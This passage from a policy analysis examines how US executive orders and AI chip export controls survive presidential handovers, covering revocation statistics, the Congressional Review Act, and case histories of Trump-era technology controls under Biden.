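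Thrower's later study examines how a sitting president's political position affects the decision to revoke orders. Of 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013, presidents revoked 33 percent and substantively amended 11 percent. The odds that a president would revoke an order in a given year were 86 percent lower under divided government than under unified government. They were 83 percent lower when 46 percent of the public disapproved of the president than when 28 percent did. Neither condition significantly reduced amendments, probably because smaller changes attract less opposition.

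The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because the results of the 2017 study changed so easily. If the pattern is right, a weak president may amend an inherited policy rather than revoke it. That restraint was missing at the two handovers that matter most here, because Biden in 2021 and Trump in 2025 both started with their own party in control of Congress.

### Few reversals until 2021, then many

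Simple counts also suggested that reversals were rare. In *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (Good Authority, 2017), the political scientists James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee found that later presidents had reversed 508 of the 4,244 orders signed from Truman through Obama, or 12 percent. Only 14 percent of those reversals came in a president's first 60 days, though that is a large share for two months out of an average six years in office.

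The 12 percent figure is lower than the 25 percent in Lowande and Poznansky's data partly because it excludes orders revoked by the president who issued them. It also can't include most of the orders Reagan revoked in bulk in 1986, since it counts no more than 64 reversals for any president.

Pfiffner and Lee found almost no difference between presidents who took over from the other party, who averaged 7.8 reversals a year, and those who succeeded an ally, who averaged 7.1. (The article prints these figures as percentages, but 508 reversals over about 72 years is roughly seven a year, so they must be annual counts.) These averages include reversals of orders from any earlier president, some of them decades old. They are not directly comparable with the 4.5-point effect of a change of party that Lowande and Poznansky found, because that study looked only at the next term, when a new president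 is most likely to be dealing with a rival's recent work.

New presidents revoked more orders at each of the next handovers. According to NCLA, a legal group that campaigns against the power of federal agencies, George W. Bush revoked five in his first 100 days, Obama nine, Trump 12 and Biden 62. Quartz counts 14 for Trump and "over 60" for Biden, but its examples show that Biden's total includes proclamations, such as those behind Trump's ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, so Biden revoked fewer executive orders than the total suggests.

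On January 20, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's actions, including 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda, which are similar directives (Federal Register, 2025). In March he signed a second list, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which revoked 19 more by the White House's count. The Washington Times (2026) found that after a year, Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders.

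Comparing these handovers requires dividing the number of orders reversed by the number the previous president left behind. The table uses totals from the Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders this year than he did* (2025). Obama signed 276 orders over two terms, and Trump signed 220 in his first.

| Handover | Period | Revocations | Predecessor's orders | Share | What the count includes |
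|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Obama to Trump | First 100 days | 12 | 276 | About 4% | Possibly some orders from earlier presidents |
| 2021, Trump to Biden | First 100 days | 62 | 220 | Below 28% | Some proclamations as well as orders |
| 2025, Biden to Trump | First day | 67 | 162 | 41% | Executive orders in Order 14148 only |
| 2025, Biden to Trump | First year | 104 | 162 | 64% | Executive orders, by a newspaper's count |

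The 2025 figures are several times the historical average, even with generous allowance for differences in counting methods. Based on the older studies, a forecaster would have expected Trump to revoke about 15 percent of Biden's orders over a whole term. Thrower's data ended in 2013, and Lowande and Poznansky's ended two days before Biden took office.

Executive Order 14148 also shows that a mass revocation can include many actions of little consequence. Of the 78 actions it revoked, 17 date from Biden's last three weeks, but 12 of those only set out who would run a department or agency if its head were absent. Six more name Covid or the pandemic in their titles, including one from 2023 on moving beyond vaccine requirements. Another set up a commission on the Supreme Court that finished its work in 2021. Three had revoked actions from Trump's first term.

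Other orders among the dozens revoked had real consequences, including those on climate, immigration and diversity programs. The list also included Biden's 2023 order on AI, but not his order of the same year on American investment in Chinese chips and AI.

Two longer-term trends may help explain the jump. The Congressional Research Service found that presidents since 2001 have tended to sign more orders in their first week and first 100 days. It suggested that as presidents make more policy by executive order, their successors have more to reverse in the same way. Lowande and Poznansky found that fewer orders now do things that are hard to take back, such as disposing of federal land, and more set internal policy or start a process.

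The jump may also have more to do with Biden and Trump themselves, who each succeeded the other. Those two handovers are too few to distinguish a lasting change in how presidents behave from an unusually bitter rivalry. For the same reason, neither 11 percent nor 64 percent is a safe forecast for the next handover.

### Routine orders and contested ones

An average revocation rate can combine orders with very different chances of being revoked. For example, a president might leave 90 routine orders and 10 fiercely contested ones, and the successor might have a 5 percent chance of revoking each routine order and a 70 percent chance of revoking each contested one. The expected number of revocations would be 4.5 routine orders plus 7 contested ones, or 11.5 out of 100. That is close to the historical average for the next term, although no individual order in the example has an 11.5 percent chance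 of revocation.

The contested Mexico City policy changed at every handover between parties from 1993 to 2021. It bars American aid to foreign organizations that provide abortions or give advice about them. Reagan introduced it, Clinton ended it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama ended it again, Trump restored and expanded it, and Biden ended it once more. Presidents made several of those changes through memoranda, so studies of executive orders omit them.

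Rules on government secrecy followed a similar pattern over a longer period, according to Good Authority. Carter replaced Nixon's order on classified documents with a more open one, Reagan tightened the rules again, and Clinton reversed Reagan's changes. Pfiffner and Lee concluded that only a few orders really set policy, and that those few keep changing.

Which group a chip control belongs to therefore matters more than when an administration issued it. A control that both parties see as a reasonable response to China may fare more like a routine order, however important it is. One that the next president has publicly attacked may have a much worse chance of surviving than any average would suggest.

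Presidents also have a reason to keep some policies they would not have chosen. In *Why Revoking Trump's Executive Orders Isn't Enough To Undo Their Effects*, an article from early in Biden's presidency, Thrower points out that presidents want power as well as policy, so they are more likely to keep an order that adds to their own influence. Thrower calls these motives institutional rather than partisan. Export controls seem to fit this well. A license requirement gives the president a say over which companies and countries get American chips. A new president can use that power for different ends, but would lose it by dropping the requirement. This suggests that the requirement will often last while the standard for granting a license changes, as happened with the H200 in January 2026.

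The statistics barely capture changes of that kind, and they count an order as having survived even if officials have stopped applying it. They can also miss formal changes, because presidents choose whether to say that they are revoking, superseding or amending an order. For her later study, Thrower had to read superseded orders one by one, and found that of those with substantive changes, 45 percent amounted to revocations and 55 percent to amendments.

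Counting presidential orders can also overstate how much policy changed. In his first week, Obama signed an order to close the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, reversing one of the best-known policies of the Bush years. The order would count as a clear change of policy in 2009, but the facility was still open 15 years later.

### What a signature cannot reverse

Lowande and Poznansky were mainly interested in this gap between orders and results. They call an outcome "immutable" if reversing it is impractical or much more expensive than leaving it in place. Such outcomes typically come from orders that give away, move or alter government property, or assign property or people to a particular use. For example, a president once set aside land in Nevada for target practice, and years of bombing left it fit for little else. The government later used it for nuclear tests.

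About 41 percent of all the orders Lowande and Poznansky studied fell into this category. Leaving aside ceremonial orders, presidents eventually revoked 21 percent of the orders in this category and 30 percent of the rest. After allowing for political conditions, orders in this category were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term. A new president gains less by revoking an order whose effects will remain anyway. Lowande and Poznansky also expected a change of party to matter less for these orders, but the evidence was too weak to show whether it did.

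The study sorted 63 percent of the orders automatically, by looking for certain phrases in their titles, and some of those phrases cover export controls. Orders on the "continuation of export control regulations", which presidents used to keep controls in force when the old statute had lapsed, went into the easily reversible group, together with orders about medals and flags. Orders "imposing sanctions" went into the other group. Classifying export controls as easily reversible makes sense for a restriction, because if a president drops a license requirement for chips, exporters can start shipping almost immediately.

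It makes less sense for a permission. Once a Chinese company has received 50,000 advanced chips, a later president can stop the next shipment but can't get those chips back. The weights of an AI model would be even harder to recover, because a company can copy them. On this reasoning, a president who loosens chip controls constrains a successor more than one who tightens them, even if both rules take the same amount of paperwork to undo.

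Restrictions can also have lasting effects, though these take longer to appear. Lowande and Poznansky mention a common prediction that companies would rearrange their supply chains in response to the tariffs of Trump's first term and keep the new arrangements after the tariffs ended. Chip controls could have a similar effect, since a Chinese buyer that spends several years adapting its software to Huawei's processors may not return to Nvidia when a new president allows it.

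## What Congress's fast-track veto has and has not undone

Presidents and agencies carried out nearly all the reversals in those studies. Congress can also cancel an agency's rule, and the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 gives it a quick way to do so. It has used the act much more since 2017 than before, mostly against rules left by an outgoing president. In early 2025 it could have canceled several chip controls this way, including the AI Diffusion Rule, but it canceled none of them.

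### From submission to signature

Before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send it to the House, the Senate and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. The act uses the APA's definition of a rule, which covers much guidance as well as regulations. The act excludes rules about a particular party, rules on an agency's own management or staff, and internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders.

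ECRA's exemption from most of the APA does not seem to protect BIS from the CRA, which is a separate chapter of the U.S. Code. BIS submits rules to Congress, and GAO has applied the CRA to BIS. But the CRA doesn't cover some of the tools a president can use most easily. Congress can't use it to overturn an executive order, because the president is not an agency. The CRA probably doesn't cover a letter telling one company that it needs a license either, because GAO excludes documents that address an identified party and are based on that party's circumstances.

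After Congress receives a rule, any member has 60 days to introduce a joint resolution disapproving it. Long recesses don't count, because the period is measured in days of "continuous session", according to The National Law Review's *Potential Election Year Shakeup* (2024). The Senate has a separate 60-day period to vote on the resolution under fast-track rules, counting only days when it meets. If the responsible committee does nothing for 20 days, 30 senators can sign a petition to bring the resolution to the floor, according to the Consumer Federation of America. Debate lasts at most ten hours, senators can't offer amendments, and a simple majority is enough to pass the resolution, whereas most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. The House has no such fast-track procedure, so its majority leaders decide whether to hold a vote.

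The president can then sign or veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Return of the Congressional Review Act* explains. Once the resolution becomes law, the rule has no force and is treated as though it had never taken effect. The agency may not issue another rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later statute specifically authorizes it. The act also bars courts from reviewing actions that Congress and others take under it, according to Hart-Curran's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026).

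The carryover window prevents agencies from avoiding review by submitting rules just before Congress adjourns. If an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 working days left in a session, both 60-day periods run in full in the next session, starting on its fifteenth working day. The count runs backward from the last day of the session, so the window's opening date varies. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *After Midnight* (2024) gives the opening dates for three earlier Congresses as August 7, 2018, August 21, 2020, and August 9, 2022. In 2024, a widely circulated early estimate was May 22, and agencies hurried to finish contested rules in April and early May, but the window didn't open until August 16.

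### The record since 1996

| Period | Rules canceled | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | A late Clinton rule on workplace ergonomics |
| First Trump term | 16 | 14 late Obama rules and two actions of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| 2021 | 3 | Late rules from Trump's first term |
| 2025 | 22 | Biden-era rules and other actions |
| 2026, through April | At least 1 | A Biden-era ban on new mining in a Minnesota forest |

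Nearly all of the 42 resolutions signed through 2025 came after a handover between parties in which the new president's party also controlled both chambers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains that the Congressional Review Act is most powerful then, because the outgoing president can no longer veto the resolutions. Even so, Democrats canceled no rules under the act in 2009, when they held the presidency and both chambers. None of the 42 resolutions concerned an export control.

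The risk to any single rule issued late in a president's term has been small. According to Inside Energy & Environment's *Biden Administration Rulemakings at Risk for Congressional Review Act Cancellation* (2025), the new Congress could have voted on more than 1,000 rules. It canceled 13 of the rules that agencies had submitted in the usual way, or about 1 percent. Most of the 1,000 were routine, but economic importance alone does not seem to make a rule a target. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that 75 percent of the rules Congress overturned at the start of Trump's first term were not major.

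### Did Congress stretch the act in 2025?

Jones and Revesz's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, published in The Regulatory Review, examines all 22 resolutions that Trump signed that year. Eighteen dealt with environmental matters, including energy standards for appliances. The other four concerned banks, payment apps and digital assets. The accompanying table, *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025*, lists when each agency acted and how the action reached Congress.

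Of the 13 rules that agencies submitted in the usual way, nine were published after the November election. One of these, dated January 21, 2025, set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. The new administration could not withdraw it because it had appeared in the hurried edition of the Federal Register that Vaeth complained about, but Congress could cancel it.

Five of the 13 rules had deadlines that came out of lawsuits, mostly by groups that wanted the rules. Congress overturned those five within months, which also barred the agencies from issuing similar ones. Another six never went through OIRA's review at the White House. OIRA had reviewed and released the other two without a court deadline, out of more than 100 major rules in the window.

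Jones and Revesz credit OIRA with keeping the losses low. Before August, it pushed through the administration's most important rules, such as limits on greenhouse gases from cars and power plants, and it then judged which later rules could safely go ahead. Revesz ran OIRA at the time, so he is assessing his own work. The numbers fit their account, but they would look much the same if Republicans had not cared about most of the remaining rules.

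The legal dispute concerns the other nine resolutions. Three of them canceled federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards than the rest of the country. Biden's Environmental Protection Agency had not submitted the waivers to Congress, because it considered them decisions about one state's request. GAO and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's procedure, concluded that the waivers were not rules under the act. Congress canceled them anyway after Trump's officials submitted them.

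Six more resolutions canceled land plans from the Bureau of Land Management, the oldest from 2022. The bureau had never submitted the plans to Congress. Republicans asked GAO whether the plans were rules, GAO said they were, and the Senate counted its fast-track period from that answer. Jones and Revesz argue that Congress could use the same method to cancel almost any unsubmitted agency action since 1996, which would make it hard for anyone to rely on old decisions.

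Dudley and Balla describe many of the same events more calmly in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). They call the wider use "unanticipated" but do not call it unlawful. In their account, much of the problem starts when agencies don't submit guidance, land orders and similar documents, because the 60-day period for an unsubmitted document never begins and so never ends. They advise agencies to submit more. They also cite an April 2026 GAO report, which found that agencies often can't tell when Congress has officially received a rule and recommended that Congress define official receipt. Some conservatives want to go further. The Washington Examiner's *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* (2026) welcomed the 22 cancellations as a start on recovering power that Congress had given away.

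Jones and Revesz have the better case on the California waivers, where Congress overruled both GAO and the Senate parliamentarian. Their objection to the land plans is legally weaker, since the act requires agencies to submit all rules and GAO found that these were rules. The objection is stronger on practical grounds. Congress used the same method to cancel the Minnesota mining ban more than three years after the Biden administration imposed it, in a resolution that became law on April 27, 2026, according to LegiList's *Administrative law and regulatory procedures*.

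BIS relies heavily on guidance and announcements. If it has not submitted them to Congress, a future Congress could ask GAO whether they count as rules and vote to overturn them years later.

### Which chip rules the 2025 Congress could have canceled

The carryover window applies between any two sessions of Congress, including the two yearly sessions of the same Congress. The table shows how it applies to the main chip rules, assuming BIS submitted each one around its publication date.

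| Rule | Published | Next session's chance to cancel it | Could Congress still cancel it in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip rule | October 13, 2022 | 2023, since the window opened on August 9, 2022 | No |
| October 2023 chip rule | October 25, 2023 | 2024, since only 70 calendar days of the session remained | No |
| December 2024 rule on memory and chipmaking tools | December 5, 2024 | 2025, since the window opened on August 16, 2024 | Yes |
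| AI Diffusion Rule | January 15, 2025 | Not needed in 2025 | Yes, as a new rule |
| Foundry due diligence rule | January 16, 2025 | Not needed in 2025 | Yes, as a new rule |

Congress had a second chance to overturn the 2022 and 2023 rules, but Biden was still president and could have vetoed any resolution. In 2023 he vetoed several resolutions against other rules, including one against his student debt relief plan, and Congress overrode none of those vetoes.

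The two January 2025 rules did not need the carryover window, because the new Congress had convened on January 3 and could take them up as new business. Congress had time to act on rules from that month. Besides the refrigerator standards, it canceled a January 13 rule on motor vehicles in a single recreation area in Utah and Arizona.

No BIS rule appears among the 22 resolutions. In fact, none of them concerned any part of the Commerce Department.

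### Why Congress left the chip rules alone

Republicans had little reason to cancel the December 2024 rule, which tightened controls on China. It is harder to explain why they did not cancel the AI Diffusion Rule, because the new administration called it "ill-conceived" and said in May 2025 that it would remove it.

One likely reason is that the administration did not need Congress's help. The act can spare an ordinary agency a year or more of rulemaking and lawsuits, but BIS can mostly avoid both without it. BIS could also stop enforcing the rule immediately, as it did two days before most companies had to comply. By then most of the Senate's fast-track period had passed.

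A resolution is also a crude way to change a complicated rule, because the wording the act prescribes only lets Congress cancel the whole rule. A resolution against the AI Diffusion Rule would have cancelled even the provisions that BIS has kept.

If Congress had canceled the AI Diffusion Rule in March 2025, the larger problem would have come later, when the administration wanted to issue its own controls. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026, BIS introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule had also required licenses for chips going to Malaysia, so it would have been unclear whether the new requirement was "substantially the same" as the canceled rule.

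The answer depends on whether a court compares the two rules as a whole or provision by provision. BIS would probably win if the court compared them as a whole, because a worldwide licensing system that also covers AI models looks quite different from a rule on five countries and remote access to chips. If the court compared them provision by provision, the requirement for Malaysia could be unlawful until Congress passed a statute allowing it.

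Courts have rarely considered how similar a new rule can be to one Congress has canceled. In 2025 a panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a rule on data breaches that resembled part of a broader privacy rule Congress had canceled in 2017. Jones and Revesz welcome this narrow reading of the ban on reissuing canceled rules because it leaves agencies more power to regulate. Critics warned of a "national template" for evading Congress. In August 2026 the full court agreed to rehear the case (Guillén 2026, *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*). The panel's decision came too late to reassure anyone deciding what to do about the AI Diffusion Rule in the spring of 2025.

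A company challenging the Malaysia requirement would still have had a difficult case, because ECRA would have required it to show that BIS plainly broke a clear command. "Substantially the same" is not very clear unless the new rule is close to a copy. Even so, the ban would have given opponents an argument against every later chip rule, and it would also have bound future presidents. An administration that wanted to use chip exports as a bargaining tool had good reason to keep its power over them intact, though it's unclear whether anyone in Congress or the White House considered this.

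### When a decision not to enforce a rule is itself a rule

BIS's choice to ignore the AI Diffusion Rule instead of repealing it led to a different dispute under the act. Commerce had announced its plans in two slightly different versions of a press release. A PDF dated May 12, 2025, said the department had "initiated" a rescission, while a web page dated May 13 said it had "announced" one. Both said officials had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

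On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the rescission in that press release was a rule under the CRA. The act doesn't provide for such requests. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) attributes them to unwritten norms under which GAO judges whether an action that an agency has not submitted to Congress is a rule.

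Commerce argued in its January 30, 2026 reply to GAO that the press release only marked the start of a rulemaking and so was not a final action. It relied on a D.C. Circuit test under which an action is final only if the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. Commerce also argued that, in announcing non-enforcement, it was merely telling the public how it meant to use its discretion.

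In an opinion issued on May 12, 2026, GAO agreed with Commerce that Congress had no final rescission to review, because the department had not taken the steps needed to remove the rule. But GAO found that the non-enforcement policy was already final, because Commerce had given staff a definite instruction and had not asked for comments, issued a draft or identified any other process that might change it. GAO also rejected the D.C. Circuit's test, which determines when a private party can sue and has no bearing on when Congress can review a rule.

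GAO then checked whether the announcement met the definition of a rule. The announcement came from an agency, applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered, concerned future conduct and put a policy into effect. The only exception seriously in question was the one for internal procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders.

Commerce compared its announcement to a 2018 Justice Department memorandum that told prosecutors to charge everyone who crossed the border illegally. GAO had decided that the memorandum fell under the exception because crossing illegally was already a crime and remained one. It had reached a similar conclusion about the Education Department's year of not penalizing borrowers who missed student loan payments, because they still owed the payments and interest kept building up.

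GAO saw the chip announcement differently, because exporters no longer had to meet the AI Diffusion Rule's license and other requirements but also lost the new license exceptions it would have given them. GAO thought the announcement was closer to a January 2026 case, in which a regulator had told some credit unions that they no longer had to report certain fee income. Commerce had also weakened its own argument by telling GAO that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

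GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit the press release to Congress before the non-enforcement policy could take effect. But GAO can't force an agency to comply, and the act's limits on court review make it difficult for anyone else to do so. After the opinion, the law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not submitted the press release or indicated whether it would. The firm advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, even though the government was not enforcing it.

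On May 18, Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026), as senators often do with GAO opinions to mark the start of the fast-track period. Congress seems to have done nothing further with it. A resolution would have needed Trump's signature. If enacted, it would have voided the announcement and barred BIS from issuing another like it, but it could not have made officials bring a case against any particular exporter.

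### Using the act to defend a control

Loosening a control usually requires a rule too, so members of Congress can use the act to try to block the change. The clearest attempt is S.J. Res. 112, a resolution against the one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule. If it became law, it would void the suspension and put the Affiliates Rule back into effect.

Warren introduced the resolution on March 5, 2026, with ten other Democrats, including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. BIS had published the suspension almost four months earlier, but the resolution was still in time because of the carryover between sessions. The Senate Banking Committee did not act on it. On April 30 a petition moved it from the committee to the Senate's calendar, according to the U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026). It was still there in June, the latest status available from the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*A joint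 resolution providing for congressional disapproval*). If the Senate takes no further action, the resolution will expire with the current Congress in January 2027.

Other resolutions from Senate Democrats got as far as a vote in 2026 and failed:

| Date | Resolution | What it would have canceled | Vote to take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | S.J. Res. 107 | Tax guidance that affected credits for wind and solar projects | 47–53 |
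| May 13 | S.J. Res. 132 | The withdrawal of a consumer protection rule for members of the military | 48–52 |
| June 16 | S.J. Res. 190 | A rule limiting appeals in immigration cases | 46–48 |

The first two results come from the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) and the third from Bloomberg Government's *Senate Blocks Move to Change Trump Immigration Review Board Rule* (2026). The May vote is the closest comparison because that resolution also tried to restore a protection the administration had removed. The Senate roll call shows that Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to support it. A resolution on China might attract a few more, but it would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it.

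Passing the Senate would not have been enough, because Republicans also controlled the House and Trump would have had to sign a law canceling his own administration's policy. Brugger and Davidson (2026), in *Democrats plan to deploy CRA resolutions against Trump agenda*, wrote that the measures "won't become law" and were meant to put Republicans on the defensive. Balla, Dooling and Perez have found that both parties use such resolutions, and not only to cancel rules just after a handover.

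Because the president can veto Congress's resolutions, the Congressional Review Act is much better at removing an inherited control than at protecting one. A new president will usually be willing to sign a resolution repealing a rival's rule. When the sitting president loosens a control, opponents need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, as with any other bill.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

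Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). From January they can bring resolutions to a vote in the House as well as the Senate, and pass them without Republican support.

The chip rule that BIS published on November 19, 2026, falls within the carryover window because the current Congress ends on January 3, only 45 days later, which left fewer than 60 working days in the session. The rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, so Congress can now vote on the rescission that GAO had found too early to review.

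Democrats are still far short of the votes to override a veto. *So, About That Election* (Washington Policy Review, 2026) reports that they had won at least 54 Senate seats and 254 House seats by November 8, with two Senate races and 19 House races undecided. Even if they won all of those, they would have 56 senators and 273 representatives. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes, so at least 11 Republican senators and 17 Republican representatives would have to join them.

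Democrats also might not want to cancel the whole rule. A resolution would restore the AI Diffusion Rule, at least on paper, but it would also remove the new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, and BIS would need permission from Congress to issue similar ones. Democrats have more reason to target measures that only loosen controls, and forcing Trump to veto such a resolution could at least draw attention to the issue.

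The act could become more useful to supporters of chip controls after the next presidential election. If Trump's officials loosen a control by rule in the last months of 2028, and Democrats win the presidency and both chambers, the new Congress could cancel that rule in early 2029. The ban on similar rules would then have the opposite effect from the Malaysia example, preventing later presidents from loosening the control in substantially the same way without a new statute. BIS could still approve more licenses under the existing standard.

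## Case histories from the 2021 handover: Trump's late technology controls under Biden

In 2021 Congress canceled three late rules from Trump's first term, but none concerned technology exports, so the Biden administration decided what happened to Trump's technology controls. Trump and his agencies had imposed a series of restrictions on Chinese technology companies during 2020 and the first weeks of 2021, many of them after he lost the November election. Biden kept several, rewrote one and revoked three.

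The table gives publication dates for agency rules and signing dates for executive orders.

| Control | Date | Days before the handover | Form | Under Biden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rules for Huawei | May 19 and August 20, 2020 | 246 and 153 | Agency rules | Kept and built on |
| Orders on TikTok and WeChat | August 6, 2020 | 167 | Executive orders | Revoked |
| Order on investment in Chinese military companies | November 12, 2020 | 69 | Executive order | Rewritten |
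| Order on the government's own use of AI | December 3, 2020 | 48 | Executive order | Kept |
| Entity List entry for the chipmaker SMIC | December 22, 2020 | 29 | Agency rule | Kept |
| Order on eight more Chinese apps | January 5, 2021 | 15 | Executive order | Revoked |
| Supply-chain rule | January 19, 2021 | 1 | Interim final rule | Kept and built on |
| Executive Order 13984, on cloud customers | January 19, 2021 | 1 | Executive order | Kept, but never carried out |

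Controls issued later in Trump's term did not fare worse than earlier ones. Biden rescinded the TikTok and WeChat orders, which were more than five months old at the handover, but neither of the two controls issued on Trump's last full day in office.

### Huawei and SMIC

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but foreign manufacturers could still use American tools to make its chips. Huawei relied on one of them, TSMC in Taiwan, for its most advanced processors.

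In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended its reach to those factories. It added a label, "footnote 1", to the Entity List entries for Huawei and its foreign affiliates, and required a license for certain foreign-made goods if the supplier knew they were going to a company with that label. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* explains that the goods had to derive both from specified types of American technology or software and from technology or software that Huawei had developed. Huawei could therefore still buy standard chips designed by other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) closed that gap in August. According to Baker McKenzie, it also ended a temporary license that had allowed some dealings with Huawei and added 38 more affiliates to the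 list.

Gina Raimondo, Biden's nominee for commerce secretary, did not promise at her January 2021 confirmation hearing to keep Huawei on the Entity List. After Republican senators objected, she wrote that she had no reason to think the listed companies did not belong there. Her department kept the rule and enforced it. In April 2023 BIS fined the American company Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million hard drives without a license. The sales had started under Trump and continued until September 2021, eight months into Biden's presidency.

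The rule was less strict than its text suggests. From November 2020 to April 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and granted 69 percent of applications, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released later that year. The totals cover months under both presidents, so they don't show which administration was more lenient. Companies also do not use every license they get. Biden's officials later became much stricter. In 2024, without needing to change the rule, they revoked licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei.

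The footnote was also easy to reuse. BIS can write a new footnote with its own conditions and attach it to any company on the list, or apply the same approach to a whole country, as it did with Russia in 2022. Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024) describes Biden's wider limits on China's access to advanced chips, which began in October 2022, as an expansion of Trump's campaign against Huawei. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the version for advanced chips when it rewrote its rules in November 2026, so the technique has survived two handovers.

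The entry for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was narrower from the start. BIS listed the company on December 18, 2020. The formal notice four days later covered 77 organizations and cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and China's military industry, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Publishes Additions to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). For most of the others, BIS presumed that it would deny any license. For SMIC, that presumption applied only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below, a label for the most advanced manufacturing methods, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70 entities to Entity List, including many in China*. BIS reviewed license applications for SMIC's other items case by case.

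SMIC could not yet make such chips. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020), a Commerce official called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline" and said SMIC would certainly need an American tool to cross it. But few chipmaking tools are uniquely required for newer chips, because many also work for older ones. In the same months as the Huawei figures, BIS approved more than nine in ten applications to supply SMIC, worth almost $42 billion in total.

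Biden kept SMIC on the Entity List, but the company still made chips of the kind the listing was meant to prevent. Outside analysts identified a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in 2022, and Huawei used one in a phone the next year. The listing's text and enforcement both lasted, but it had never been very strict, so its survival shows little about how strict controls fare.

### The supply-chain rule

In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over foreign technology in American communications networks and gave Commerce the power to block purchases of it. Commerce published the procedures for using that power on January 19, 2021, as an interim final rule. The rule let the department investigate and ban deals involving hardware, software or services from "foreign adversaries", a list that included China and Russia.

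Unlike most chip rules, the rule was exposed to the inauguration-day freeze, because it was not due to take effect until March 22. Business groups thought it was far too broad and asked the new administration to delay it. Commerce let it take effect on schedule and sent subpoenas to several Chinese companies the same month.

Trump's officials created the rule on their last full day in office, but the Biden administration made little public use of it for three years. The program moved to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2022, according to the bureau, which issued the first ban in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. In January 2025, four days before Biden left office, BIS used the same authority to publish a ban on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. The second Trump administration let the car ban take effect in March.

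The 2021 rule may have survived partly because it banned nothing in particular. A new administration could keep the power to issue bans without issuing any it disliked. Thrower's argument that presidents keep policies that add to their own influence fits this case better than any other from 2021.

### The investment order

On November 12, 2020, Trump signed an order banning Americans from investing in companies that the Defense Department had identified as "Communist Chinese military companies". Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) notes that SMIC was one of them. The ban took effect on January 11, nine days before the handover. In response to the order, the New York Stock Exchange said it would remove three Chinese telecom companies, dropped the plan, and then revived it, all within a week.

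The order was weak because it relied on the Defense Department's list. The department compiled that list under a 1998 law that covered only companies owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military, government or defense industry. The department's evidence against Xiaomi included the company's investments in AI and 5G networks, and an award its founder had received for helping to build Chinese socialism. A judge blocked Xiaomi's designation in March 2021 and, in May, blocked the designation of Luokung, a mapping company. The government agreed to take Xiaomi off the list instead of appealing.

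Biden rewrote the order on June 3, 2021. He moved the list from the Defense Department to the Treasury, which runs most American sanctions and has far more practice defending them in court. He also changed the test for listing a company from having a link to the army to operating in China's defense or surveillance technology sector, which is much easier to prove. The first list named 59 companies, including Huawei and SMIC, and left out Xiaomi and Luokung.

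The ban on buying shares continued for largely the same reason, and Biden extended it to surveillance companies. Although he formally only amended Trump's order, he changed the policy's details considerably while keeping its purpose.

### The app orders

The orders on TikTok and WeChat hardly took effect. Trump signed them on August 6, 2020, and gave Commerce 45 days to define the banned transactions. A judge in California blocked the WeChat ban in September because it probably violated the First Amendment, since many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. Two other judges blocked the restrictions on TikTok. The orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, which does not let a president regulate personal communications or the exchange of "informational materials".

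Trump signed a third order on January 5, 2021, against eight more apps, including the payment service Alipay. It again gave Commerce 45 days to define the banned transactions. That period ended a month after he left office, so the order could ban nothing unless Biden's officials wrote the definitions.

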